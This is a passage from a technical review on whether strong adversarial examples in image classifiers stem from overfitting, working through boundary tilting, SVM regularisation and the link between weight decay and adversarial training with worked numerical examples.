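# Regularisation strength and adversarial vulnerability: are the strongest adversarial examples a symptom of overfitting?

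## Adversarial examples, overfitting and the claim that links them

Adversarial examples are inputs to which someone has deliberately made small changes so that a machine-learning system gives a different answer. In the best-known cases, a neural network that classifies a photograph correctly may label it an ostrich after changes too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and researchers have argued about what causes adversarial examples ever since.

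In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) attributed the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting, which occurs when a model follows its training data too closely. They proposed countering it with regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting. The idea is appealing because almost every training procedure already has a regularisation setting that can be increased. Testing it requires care because "overfitting" has at least three meanings in this literature and the claim covers only some adversarial examples.

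### A classifier with two pixels

Take images that have only two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier that sorts them into "dark" and "bright". A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds a constant and looks at the sign of the result. Let the score be

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.5

where a positive score means "bright". The images that score exactly zero form a straight line across the square of possible images. That line is the decision boundary. The image (0.6, 0.6) scores 0.7, so the classifier calls it bright. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change that carries the image over the line.

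The size of the smallest change that reaches the boundary depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it. The length of this path is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, which is 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Lowering both pixels by 0.1 reaches the boundary, so the L∞ distance is 0.1. The L0 norm is the number of changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changes. The L0 distance is 1, because lowering x₂ alone by 0.175 reaches the boundary.

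Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* that researchers rely on these norms because it is hard to define a measure of what the human eye notices. Distances in different norms are not comparable, and the choice of norm matters more as images grow. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L2 length of 0.14 in the two-pixel case, but 2.8 for the 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

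### Finding the perturbation

A *strong adversarial example* needs only a very small perturbation, whereas a *strong attack* is a search method that reliably finds adversarial examples where they exist. The two-pixel classifier needs no search, because a formula gives the nearest point on its boundary. A neural network's boundary curves through thousands of dimensions, and finding its nearest point is hard in general. Szegedy and colleagues approximated the perturbation of least L2 length that produces a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Most later studies fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attacker may make, and check whether any change within it succeeds.

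Two attacks recur throughout the literature. Both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that makes the model's error worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction, once:

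x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

On the image (0.6, 0.6) with ε = 0.11, FGSM lowers both pixels by 0.11, which drops the score to −0.07 and changes the classification to "dark". For a linear classifier, no other attack within the same L∞ budget lowers the score further. When the decision boundary curves, one long step can fail to cross it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps, recomputing the gradient after each and pulling the image back whenever it leaves the permitted region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued from experiments that other attacks relying only on gradients are unlikely to do much better than PGD.

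Robust error is the share of test inputs that an attacker can get misclassified within the budget. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) count an input as an error if any point within the budget gets the wrong label. Experimenters usually cannot check every point, so they run an attack and count its successes. For instance, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, use "robust error" for the error rate under PGD. Such a count cannot exceed the true figure, and may fall far below it if the attack is weak. For this reason, Machado and colleagues warn against evaluating a defence with FGSM alone. In the worst case, called gradient masking, the gradients mislead the attack and a vulnerable model looks safe.

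### λ, C and adversarial training

Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, adds to the training loss a penalty on the squared size of the weights. A factor λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Under plain gradient descent this comes to the same thing as shrinking the weights a little at every step, which Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, write as

W ← W − ηλW

where η is the learning rate. Values of λ do not carry over from paper to paper. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, divide the penalty by the number of units in the layer, so their λ of 0.01 is not everyone's 0.01.

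Support vector machines (SVMs) look for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Their soft-margin parameter C sets the penalty for leaving a training example inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. A high C forces the classifier to fit nearly every training example, so a low C means strong regularisation.

Smaller weights do not in themselves make a linear classifier safer. Halving all three numbers in the two-pixel score halves every score but leaves the boundary where it was, so the image (0.6, 0.6) is still 0.14 away from it. Weight decay can protect a linear classifier only by changing where the boundary ends up after training.

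In adversarial training, an attack perturbs the training inputs to raise the loss as far as the budget allows, and the model then trains on the perturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], where θ is the model's parameters and δ is any perturbation within the budget.

### Three things called overfitting

In the textbook sense, overfitting is a gap between training and test error on unperturbed data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, define this generalisation gap as the difference between a classifier's error rate on its training sample and its probability of error on a fresh example from the same source. In the classical picture, a family of models underfits if it is so simple that even its best member predicts badly. A family that is too flexible overfits, because it matches the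 training data very well but does worse on new data. Regularisation accepts a somewhat worse fit to the training data in exchange for a simpler model.

People also say "overfitting" when a model fits noisy examples exactly. Suppose somebody labels the image (0.6, 0.6) "dark" by mistake, and training bends the boundary until the classifier outputs "dark" for it. A model that matches every training label, mistakes included, interpolates the data. Statisticians long assumed that such a model would predict badly, so "overfitting" came to mean both the close fit and the bad predictions, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) observe in *Deep learning*. They use the word only for the close fit, because deep networks often fit noisy data almost perfectly and still predict well. This combination is called benign overfitting. Sanyal and colleagues describe an extreme case, a classifier that is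 right everywhere except at the mislabelled training points, where it outputs the wrong label. It has fitted all the noise, but if inputs vary continuously, it will almost never err on a new input.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that networks can fit even completely random labels, and that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the clean generalisation gap small. Raising the regularisation strength λ is therefore not the same as reducing overfitting, so an experiment that raises λ has to measure overfitting separately.

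The last meaning concerns robust error, where a model resists attack on its training images but not on test images. In an experiment from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), an adversarially trained network fitted the whole training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, even under attack. Its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. Its shortfall on clean test images was much smaller, so the clean and robust gaps can differ greatly in a single model. The robust gap may also widen during adversarial training, with robust test error rising as robust training error falls. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) discusses it under the same name. A robust gap in an adversarially trained model is weak evidence about why ordinary networks, which are not trained on attacks,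 are vulnerable.

### Pockets and linearity

Two explanations of adversarial examples already existed when Tanay and Griffin wrote. One, from Szegedy and colleagues, suggested that they lie in low-probability "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling around an image rarely finds. Szegedy and colleagues compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers yet lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. Tanay and Griffin illustrated the analogy with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. It is almost never wrong on numbers drawn at random, even though there are numbers it misclassifies arbitrarily close to each of them. They objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange pattern of errors. Szegedy and colleagues had offered the idea only as a possible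 explanation and admitted that they did not know how often such inputs occur.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear. In a linear model with score w·x, shifting every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. The L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however large n becomes. If ε is 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image records, and m is 0.1, the score rises by less than 0.001 for two pixels, about 0.3 for the 784 pixels of a digit image, and about 59 for the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour photograph. Many changes that are each too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the output. Neural networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train, and Goodfellow and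 colleagues took the success of FGSM as a sign that the same arithmetic applies.

Tanay and Griffin found this unconvincing. They replied that if weights and pixels keep the same distribution as the image grows, the original score w·x also grows with n, so the perturbation's effect relative to it stays constant. This is a good objection to dimension as a sufficient cause, but it doesn't explain why some classifiers have boundaries so close to the data. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the premise used to extend the argument to networks, that a network behaves linearly near an input.

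Both groups that proposed the earlier explanations had considered overfitting and played it down. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting" to one model or one choice of training set. Goodfellow and colleagues listed insufficient regularisation among the speculative explanations that their own account made unnecessary.

### What Tanay and Griffin claimed

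The 2016 claim is that the strength of the adversarial examples seen in practice depends directly on the level of regularisation, and that the strongest ones are "symptomatic of overfitting" and "can be avoided by using a proper level of regularisation".

The claim that links adversarial examples to overfitting covers only the strongest ones. Tanay and Griffin sorted the adversarial examples of linear classifiers into three types. Their baseline was the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose average training example is closer. Type 0 examples affect even this baseline. Type 1 examples appear when a classifier gains accuracy by departing from it. Type 2 examples, the strongest, appear when the boundary keeps tilting towards directions in which the data hardly vary, after there is no more accuracy to gain. Only type 2 examples are supposed to come from overfitting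 and to disappear with proper regularisation. Fooling a well-regularised classifier with a larger, visible perturbation therefore doesn't refute the claim.

"Proper" regularisation does not mean as much as possible, because very strong regularisation drives a linear SVM back towards the nearest centroid classifier, which minimises adversarial strength by their measure but may be less accurate. They add that an L2 penalty works only if the classifier operates directly on pixel values, because once the inputs are rescaled, a small weight no longer corresponds to a small effect in pixel terms.

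Like type 2 perturbations in linear classifiers, the perturbations that fool deep networks are barely perceptible and look like random noise. From this resemblance, Tanay and Griffin conjectured that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also of type 2, produced by some non-linear counterpart of boundary tilting and caused by overfitting. If so, suitable regularisation might remove them. Tanay and Griffin added that they did not know how to regularise deep networks effectively, or whether it was possible. The resemblance is weak evidence for a common cause, and this part of the proposal needs the most support.

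They were less explicit about which kind of overfitting they meant. In 2016 they diagnosed it in digit classifiers from the clean gap, with training error approaching zero while test error rose. In 2018 they described a mechanism, as a "working hypothesis", in which the model fits noise by tilting the boundary to classify noisy training points correctly. In small linear problems, the clean gap and the fitting of noise tend to occur together. In deep networks, where benign overfitting occurs, a model can fit noise without its test error rising.

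### What would count for and against it

If the smallest successful perturbation grows as λ rises across models that differ only in λ, then regularisation increases the perturbation an attacker needs. Evidence that overfitting is involved would also require the clean gap or the number of fitted mislabelled examples to shrink over the same range of λ, while clean test error holds steady or improves. A better experiment would keep λ fixed and reduce overfitting another way, such as by correcting the labels or adding data. If the overfitting explanation is right, the required perturbation should grow there too.

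The overfitting explanation would be doubtful if the perturbation needed to fool the model kept growing well after the clean gap had closed, as the model began to underfit. A weight penalty might then be working for a different reason, for instance because it acts as a crude form of training against perturbations. For deep networks, it would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if invisible perturbations still fooled a model with almost no clean gap and no memorised noise.

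Goodfellow and colleagues raised a different objection to the overfitting explanation. Overfitting should leave quirks peculiar to the training set, yet different models, even ones trained on separate data, often make the same mistake on the same adversarial example. Evidence that perturbations contain patterns which predict labels on new data, known as non-robust features, would strengthen this objection, since a pattern that generalises is not a quirk of the sample.

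Even if robustness improves as the regularisation strength λ increases, that does not show that regularisation is enough on its own. Showing that would require robust error to fall close to clean error under a strong attack with a fixed perturbation budget. If a network's smallest adversarial perturbation doubles in size and is still invisible, the network has become more robust but is still easy to fool.

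## The geometry of a tilted boundary in linear classifiers

In a linear classifier, a single angle largely determines how far the average training example lies from the decision boundary. Training can push that angle close to 90° while barely changing which examples the classifier gets right. The overfitting explanation depends on this geometry.

### Mirror images and adversarial strength

Write the classifier as a weight vector w of length 1 and an offset b, called the bias. The signed distance of an input x from the boundary is

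d(x) = w·x + b

and its sign decides the class. The nearest point on the boundary is x − d(x)w, but there the classifier is undecided between the two classes. Tanay and Griffin go the same distance again, to the mirror image

m(x) = x − 2d(x)w

which the classifier puts in the other class as confidently as it classified the original. In the two-pixel example, the mirror image of (0.6, 0.6) is (0.432, 0.376), which scores −0.7 where the original scored 0.7.

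An image's reflection through the decision boundary need not be adversarial. In one of Tanay and Griffin's toy problems, every image has 100 × 100 pixels and a left half full of random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly, so reflecting an image through the boundary turns a black right half white and gives a valid image of the other class. Tanay and Griffin therefore say that a boundary has no adversarial examples if reflecting each class through it gives exactly the other class. Real problems are unlikely to meet such a strict condition, so a measure of how far a boundary departs from it is also needed.

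For this they use the class means, i and j. If the mirror image of i lands on j, the reflection has at least turned the average image of one class into the average image of the other. If it lands almost on top of i, a tiny change was enough to flip the classification. They define the adversarial strength for the first class as

s = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ )

which runs from 0° to 90°.

Only the boundary of the nearest centroid classifier reflects i exactly onto j. It crosses the line between the means at its midpoint and at a right angle. For any other linear classifier, let the deviation angle θ be the angle between w and the line from i to j. Let D be the distance between the means, and suppose the boundary still passes through the midpoint. Then i lies ½D cos θ from the boundary and D cos θ from its mirror image, m(i). The midpoint is equally far from i, m(i) and j, so these three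 points form a triangle with a right angle at m(i), and the side from m(i) to j has length D sin θ. The ratio in the formula is therefore tan θ, and the strength is θ.

When the boundary misses the midpoint, the two classes have different strengths. Take the nearest centroid classifier and slide its boundary halfway from the midpoint towards i. The angle θ is still zero, but the strength is now 45° for the class around i and 18° for the class around j. In general the ratio is √(sin²θ + r²) / (cos θ − r) for the class that the boundary has moved towards, where r is the shift as a fraction of ½D. For the other class the minus sign becomes a plus. (The published formulas have these two signs the wrong way round, judging by the distances in the paper's own appendix. This is harmless when r is close to zero, as Tanay and Griffin go on to assume.)

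If a classifier is accurate, most of each class lies on the correct side of the boundary, so each class mean must be more than about one standard deviation from the boundary, measured along w. The boundary can therefore be close enough to a class mean for strong adversarial examples to occur only if the class hardly varies in that direction.

### Adversarial distance

In their 2018 paper Tanay and Griffin call θ the tilting angle and derive it from a different quantity, the average signed distance of the training examples from the boundary:

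d_adv = (1/n) Σ y·d(x)

Here y is −1 for the class around i and +1 for the class around j, so misclassified examples count as negative. If the classes are equally large, the bias enters half the terms with a plus and half with a minus, and it cancels. What remains is ½ w·(j − i), or

d_adv = ½D cos θ

When the means are 10 units apart, the adversarial distance is 5.0 at a tilt of 0°, 2.5 at 60° and 0.44 at 85°. The first 20° of tilt reduces the distance by only 0.3. Very strong adversarial examples occur only when the tilt is close to 90°, unless the means are already close together.

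Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already proved an upper bound of this kind. For balanced classes and a boundary through the origin, the average distance to the boundary is at most ½D + 2MR, where R is the error rate and M is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains all the data. Errors raise the bound because distances count as positive even for misclassified inputs. A linear classifier that makes no errors therefore has an average distance of at most ½D, however it is trained. If the class means nearly coincide, every accurate linear classifier is vulnerable to small perturbations, whatever the value of λ.

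### Boundary tilting

Suppose we rotate the boundary so that w leans towards z, a direction that is perpendicular to the line between the means and along which the data hardly vary. If the data do not vary along z at all, the rotation shrinks every image's distance to the boundary by the same factor, and no image changes sides as long as the tilt stays below 90°. If the data vary a little along z, a few images change sides.

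Tanay and Griffin work out how many when the data form a single Gaussian cloud centred on the boundary. Let v be the variance along the original, untilted direction of w and v_z the variance along z. Tilting from angle φ₁ to angle φ₂ then reclassifies this share of the examples:

(1/π) · [ arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan φ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan φ₁) ]

The formula is easiest to see for a round cloud, where the classifications from two lines through the centre differ only in two opposite wedges. These wedges contain a share (φ₂ − φ₁)/π of the points. Stretching a flattened cloud along z makes it round and multiplies the tangent of each tilt by √(v_z/v).

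Their example has variances of 1 and 0.000001 and a tilt that goes from 9° to 81° (10% to 90% of a right angle). In a round cloud, this rotation would reclassify 40% of the examples. In the flattened one, the tangents of the two angles, 0.158 and 6.31, shrink by a factor of 1,000, and only 0.2% of the examples change class. If the means are 10 apart and w starts in the plane of z and the line between the means, the same rotation cuts the adversarial distance from 4.94 to 0.78. Reclassification would rise sharply only in the last few degrees, reaching 1.8% at 89° and about 17% at 89.9°.

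The 0.2% is the most the error rate can change in either direction, since some of the reclassified examples may have been wrong before. This limit is probably too high for well-separated classes, because a Gaussian centred on the boundary is densest where examples change sides, whereas two distinct clusters leave that region nearly empty.

The two-pixel classifier becomes far more vulnerable if we add a third pixel that is black in every image anyone has collected and give it a weight of −100. The scores of existing images stay the same. But raising the third pixel of the bright image (0.6, 0.6, 0) by slightly more than 0.007, about two of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image, makes the classifier output "dark". *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes the same construction on a classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, using a direction in which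 the digit images do not vary. As the added weight grew, the classifier became more vulnerable to small perturbations, while its performance on natural digits stayed the same. Random noise is much less likely to reveal this vulnerability. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, random noise must be longer than the worst-case perturbation to change the output, by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of pixels.

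Badly tilted boundaries can therefore classify accurately, but training does not necessarily produce them. An SVM, for example, would put no weight on the third pixel. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) explains that an SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples from one class minus a weighted sum from the other, with equal total weight on each side. A pixel that is black throughout the training set contributes nothing to either sum. An SVM tilts its boundary in some direction only if the training data vary at least a little in that direction and the tilt reduces the training loss.

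### One noisy point

Tanay and Griffin suggest that gain comes from fitting noisy training points. They illustrate this in two dimensions, with classes that differ along one coordinate and a single noisy point. With enough L2 regularisation, training leaves the noisy point misclassified and the boundary stays upright.

Some made-up numbers show how much one such point can matter. Suppose the first class has 99 examples spread along the horizontal axis from −6 to −4, and the second has 100 examples from 4 to 6, all at height zero. The hundredth example of the first class is a mistake at (5, 0.1), in the middle of the second class. Only its height of 0.1 units distinguishes it from its neighbours, so an upright boundary cannot separate it from them. A hard-margin SVM, which must classify every training example correctly, therefore tilts its boundary 89.4° from upright. The average example was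 5 units from the upright boundary and is now about 0.06 from the tilted one.

The soft-margin SVM makes this trade-off explicit by minimising ½‖w‖² + C × (total slack). Here w can now have any length, the margin is 1/‖w‖, and slack measures how far an example falls short of the margin. The upright boundary has ½‖w‖² of 0.03 and a slack of 2.25, all from the noisy point. The tilted boundary has no slack, but its margin is so thin that ½‖w‖² is 253. Of the two, the tilted boundary has the lower objective only if C is above about 112.

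Carmichael and Marron proved that both extremes occur in every separable, balanced training set, and gave thresholds for them. If G is the gap between the two classes, any C above 2/G² gives exactly the hard-margin boundary. If n is the number of examples per class and R is the largest distance between two examples of opposite classes, any C below 2/(nR²) makes the SVM's weight vector w point exactly along the difference of the means. In the example above, the thresholds are about 253 and 0.00014. The lower threshold exists because C caps the weight of each training example in the sum that makes up w. As C falls, the margin widens until it contains every example. All the examples then have the same weight, C, and the sum reduces to a multiple of j − i.

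### How the weight penalty rescales the loss

Tanay and Griffin give a more general account that also covers logistic regression. The classifier's score is ‖w‖ times the true distance d(x), so the length of w acts as a scale on the loss. Take the hinge loss, which SVMs use:

max(0, 1 − y‖w‖d(x))

Consider one training image 5 units from the boundary on the correct side and another 0.5 units away on the wrong side. If ‖w‖ is 10, their losses are 0 and 6, so only the misclassified image contributes to the loss. If ‖w‖ is 0.01, the losses are 0.95 and 1.005. Moving either image one unit in the right direction now lowers its loss by 0.01, so training gains as much by pushing a correctly classified image further from the boundary as by correcting a misclassified one.

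For the hinge loss and the logistic loss alike, the two extremes are

large ‖w‖: loss ≈ ‖w‖ · max(−y·d(x), 0)

small ‖w‖: loss ≈ α − β‖w‖ · y·d(x)

where α and β are both 1 for the hinge loss, and ln 2 and ½ for the logistic loss. Averaged over the training set, the expression for large weights is proportional to what Tanay and Griffin call the error distance, the average depth by which examples lie on the wrong side. Minimising it is close to minimising training mistakes, including mistakes on noisy points. The expression for small weights falls as d_adv rises, so minimising it turns w towards the difference of the means. In the account that Tanay and Griffin give, λ decides where between these extremes training ends up.

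Overfitting is part of this account only when the weights are large. When they are small, the penalty increases the adversarial distance whether or not the training set contains any noise to overfit, and it continues to do so after the classifier begins to underfit. The algebra therefore predicts that d_adv rises with λ in either case. Tanay and Griffin measured both the errors and the angle on digit images across a range of regularisation strengths.

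### Which adversarial examples the claim covers

The deviation angle defines the exact borders between the three types of adversarial example. Type 0 occurs at an angle of 0°. Type 1 occurs at angles above 0° and up to θ*, the smallest angle at which some linear classifier reaches the lowest possible error rate. Type 2, the only type that the overfitting claim covers, occurs at angles above θ*, where another classifier with a smaller angle always has an error rate at least as low.

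The error rate must be measured over the classes as a whole. In the noisy example, the boundary at 89.4° makes no mistakes on the training set, so if only training error counted, that boundary would be classed as the best available and its adversarial examples as type 1.

Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that θ* need not be small. Suppose two Gaussian classes have means at (−1, −0.3) and (1, 0.3), and both have a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. The nearest centroid classifier relies mostly on the horizontal coordinate, where the classes overlap heavily, and misclassifies 29% of inputs. The most accurate linear classifier relies on the vertical coordinate and misclassifies 0.1%. Its deviation angle is 73° and its adversarial distance is 0.31, compared with 1.04 for the nearest centroid classifier. We can calculate this boundary from the true distributions, with no training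 sample to overfit, and it still has fairly strong adversarial examples. Regularisation could weaken them only by reducing accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) summarises boundary tilting as the view that adversarial examples are a product of overfitting, but omits that Tanay and Griffin attribute only type 2 to overfitting.

Low-variance directions may also cause trouble when training uses them too little, rather than too much. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak hardly varies within either class and distinguishes the remaining cases. For logistic regression, they proved that the number of gradient-descent steps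 needed to learn the low-variance feature grows with the ratio of the two variances. That ratio is a million in Tanay and Griffin's tilting example. If training stops early, the loss may be small even though the boundary is much closer to the data than the best boundary would be.

Haldar and colleagues analyse the expected loss over the whole distribution, so overfitting plays no part in their result. A weight penalty would probably increase the vulnerability here, because it discourages the large weight that a feature with little variance needs to have much effect. In their experiments with convolutional networks, accuracy under PGD kept rising long after clean test accuracy had levelled off, which fits the theory. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because gradient masking could account for some of the gain. After hundreds of passes over the data, with the training loss near zero,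 the gradients may be too small for PGD to follow.

### Is the nearest centroid classifier the right yardstick?

The formula for d_adv implies that no linear classifier has a larger average adversarial distance than the nearest centroid classifier, however many inputs the latter misclassifies. In the Gaussian example, its adversarial distance is more than three times that of the most accurate classifier. Yet if an attacker can move each input by up to 0.1 in L2 norm, the most accurate classifier's error rate rises from 0.1% to 2%, while the nearest centroid classifier's rises from 29% to 31%. The nearest centroid classifier has the lower error rate only for perturbations above about 0.27, where it misclassifies about a third of inputs. Its average distance is high because inputs far out on the correct side of the boundary outweigh the many on the wrong side. The average is also a poor guide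 to how close the nearest inputs are to the boundary, so worst-case distance needs a separate analysis.

For some problems, the centroid direction is the best one. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) considers two Gaussian classes with means at μ and −μ and the same covariance. If no direction has less variance than the direction of μ, linear classifiers achieve the lowest possible robust error in the L2 norm, and the proof reduces the problem to one dimension, along μ. Under this condition, the most accurate boundary is also perpendicular to the line between the means, so tilting it improves neither accuracy nor robustness. The Gaussian example above violates the condition because its variance is smallest in a direction nearly perpendicular to μ.

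Ignoring the bias causes a separate problem. If the means are 10 apart and the boundary shifts to pass through one of them, the classifier gets about half of that class wrong, but d_adv is still 5. Strongly regularised SVMs can end up in this position or worse. Carmichael and Marron took two classes of 20 points each and added one point to one of them. With C low enough, the SVM's direction stayed close to the difference of the means, but its boundary moved past the smaller class, and it assigned every point to the larger one. They proved that this happens in any unbalanced training set once C falls below half their lower threshold. Tanay and Griffin note in 2018 that their own strongly regularised SVMs also had very high error rates because d_adv does not depend on the bias. The 2016 definition of strength reflects a shift in the boundary, but they then simplify it to the angle, which does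 not.

A classifier with an adversarial strength of zero can still be easy to fool. Fawzi and colleagues describe a task in which images in one class contain a vertical line and those in the other a horizontal line. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the vertical class and slightly darker in the horizontal one. For 5 × 5 images with a brightness shift of 0.02, a linear classifier that adds up all the pixels makes no errors. It is also the nearest centroid classifier, so its deviation angle is zero. Yet darkening each pixel of a vertical-line image by just over 0.02 flips the classification, though the line is still plainly vertical. These adversarial examples are type 0, and regularisation would not remove them, however strong it was. Fawzi and colleagues attribute them to the classifier's lack of flexibility. For 2 × 2 images, they give a quadratic classifier that responds to the line's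 orientation, and fooling it takes an average change of 0.71, however small the brightness shift. When a linear model is too simple for the task, a more flexible one can be more robust, which is the opposite of what we would expect if overfitting were the only cause.

Other works measure tilt against different baselines. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) uses the angle to the maximum-margin classifier. In the noisy example, the maximum-margin classifier is the one at 89.4°, so the worst boundary has no tilt by this measure. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) instead compares a linear classifier with the true labelling rule. An input has an adversarial example if it lies further from the true boundary than from the learned one, and a large angle between the two boundaries can produce adversarial examples even for inputs that don't meet this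 condition. This comparison is closer to what people mean by an adversarial example, but it requires knowing the true rule, whereas anyone can compute the difference of the means from the training set.

Neural networks have no single tilt angle to compute. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundary around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on. With a two-class linear classifier, this search would end after one direction, because no step parallel to a flat boundary can cross it. In normally trained networks, it found 50 directions in which the perturbation needed to reach the boundary was still too faint to notice. A non-linear counterpart of tilting would have to explain why the boundary is close in so many directions at once.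 Paiton and colleagues leave the relation between adversarial directions and overfitting for future work.

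## When a weight penalty is equivalent to training against perturbations

An attacker can change a linear classifier's score by at most the perturbation budget multiplied by the size of the weights. A penalty on the weights therefore limits the attacker directly, whether or not the model has overfitted. Under certain conditions, training with such a penalty gives exactly the same classifier as training against a particular attacker.

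### Dual norms

A linear model gives an image x the score s(x) = w·x + b. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so an attacker trying to lower a positive score chooses the δ within the budget ε that makes w·δ as negative as possible. Under an L∞ budget, the best attack is FGSM, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation points in the opposite direction to w and lowers the score by ε times the Euclidean length of w. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker uses the whole budget on the pixel with the largest absolute weight.

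For the two-pixel classifier, with weights (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the drops are 0.7 under L∞, 0.5 under L2 and 0.4 under L1. In general the drop is ε‖w‖∗, where

‖w‖∗ = max of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

is the dual norm of the norm that measures the perturbation. L1 and L∞ are dual to each other, and L2 is dual to itself. Dividing an image's score by the dual norm gives its distance from the boundary, which is why the image that scored 0.7 was 0.1 away in L∞ and 0.14 away in L2.

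Adversarial training of a linear classifier therefore needs no search for perturbations. For any loss ℓ that falls as the correct score y·s(x) rises, the worst loss within the budget is

ℓ(y·s(x) − ε‖w‖∗)

Training against perturbations introduces a weight norm into the objective without an explicit penalty. The norm is inside the loss, whereas ordinary regularisation adds it outside, as in ℓ(y·s(x)) + λ‖w‖∗.

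### A budget shared by the whole training set

For the hinge loss, the penalty outside the loss also corresponds to an attacker. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, considered one who can move any of the training examples, as long as the lengths of all the moves add up to no more than c. They proved that if no linear boundary separates the two classes in the training set, the worst total loss this attacker can cause is

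Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·s(xᵢ)) + c‖w‖∗

This holds for every w and b, so a classifier that minimises the penalised loss also minimises the worst-case loss.

The proof uses the fact that moving an example by a length t lowers its correct score by at most t‖w‖∗. The hinge loss never rises faster than the score falls, so an attacker with a total budget of c can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖∗. The attacker reaches this limit by using the whole budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong, where the hinge loss rises exactly as fast as the score falls. Such an example exists for every boundary because the data are not separable.

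The equivalence can fail on separable data. Suppose every example is at least 1 unit from some boundary, on the correct side, and c is 0.1. Making w and b large enough reduces the worst-case hinge loss to zero, so the robust problem does not penalise large weights. The penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

SVMs usually penalise the square of the norm rather than the norm itself. Xu and colleagues note that the two penalties yield the same classifiers once the trade-off parameter is adjusted, though the value of C that matches a given c depends on the data.

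The attacker in this theorem is much weaker than the one in adversarial training. With 1,000 training images and c = 0.1, the attacker could move one image by 0.1 or all of them by 0.0001 each, whereas adversarial training with ε = 0.1 lets the attacker move every image by 0.1. Covering that case with a shared budget requires c = 100, which also protects against moving a single image by 100. Xu and colleagues consider such a large penalty too conservative. If the loss is an average instead of a sum, the same penalty has λ = ε. A weight penalty can therefore replace adversarial training, but only by minimising an upper bound on its loss.

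Xu and colleagues also reverse Tanay and Griffin's order of cause and effect, arguing that robustness prevents overfitting. They treat test examples as perturbed copies of training examples, so a classifier that withstands perturbations of its training data should also do well on new data. They used this idea to give a new proof that regularised SVMs are consistent, meaning that their error approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows. The equality itself doesn't settle which is the cause, because it also holds for a w that underfits.

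The theorem helps explain why Tanay and Griffin restrict L2 regularisation to classifiers that operate directly on pixel values. An L2 penalty guards against perturbations up to the same length in every direction of the input space used for training. If each pixel is first rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, a budget of 0.1 covers a brightness change of only 0.0001 in a pixel whose original standard deviation was 0.001. The protection is therefore weakest in the low-variance directions, where boundary tilting does the most harm. Xu and colleagues observe that this kind of rescaling often improves generalisation, so it could reduce overfitting while leaving the classifier more exposed to adversarial perturbations.

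### Shifting the data and rescaling the loss

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, compared the two methods through the signed distance y·d(x), which is positive for correctly classified examples. The logistic loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−‖w‖·y·d(x))). An attacker with an L2 budget subtracts ε from the distance, which gives

log(1 + exp(−‖w‖·(y·d(x) − ε)))

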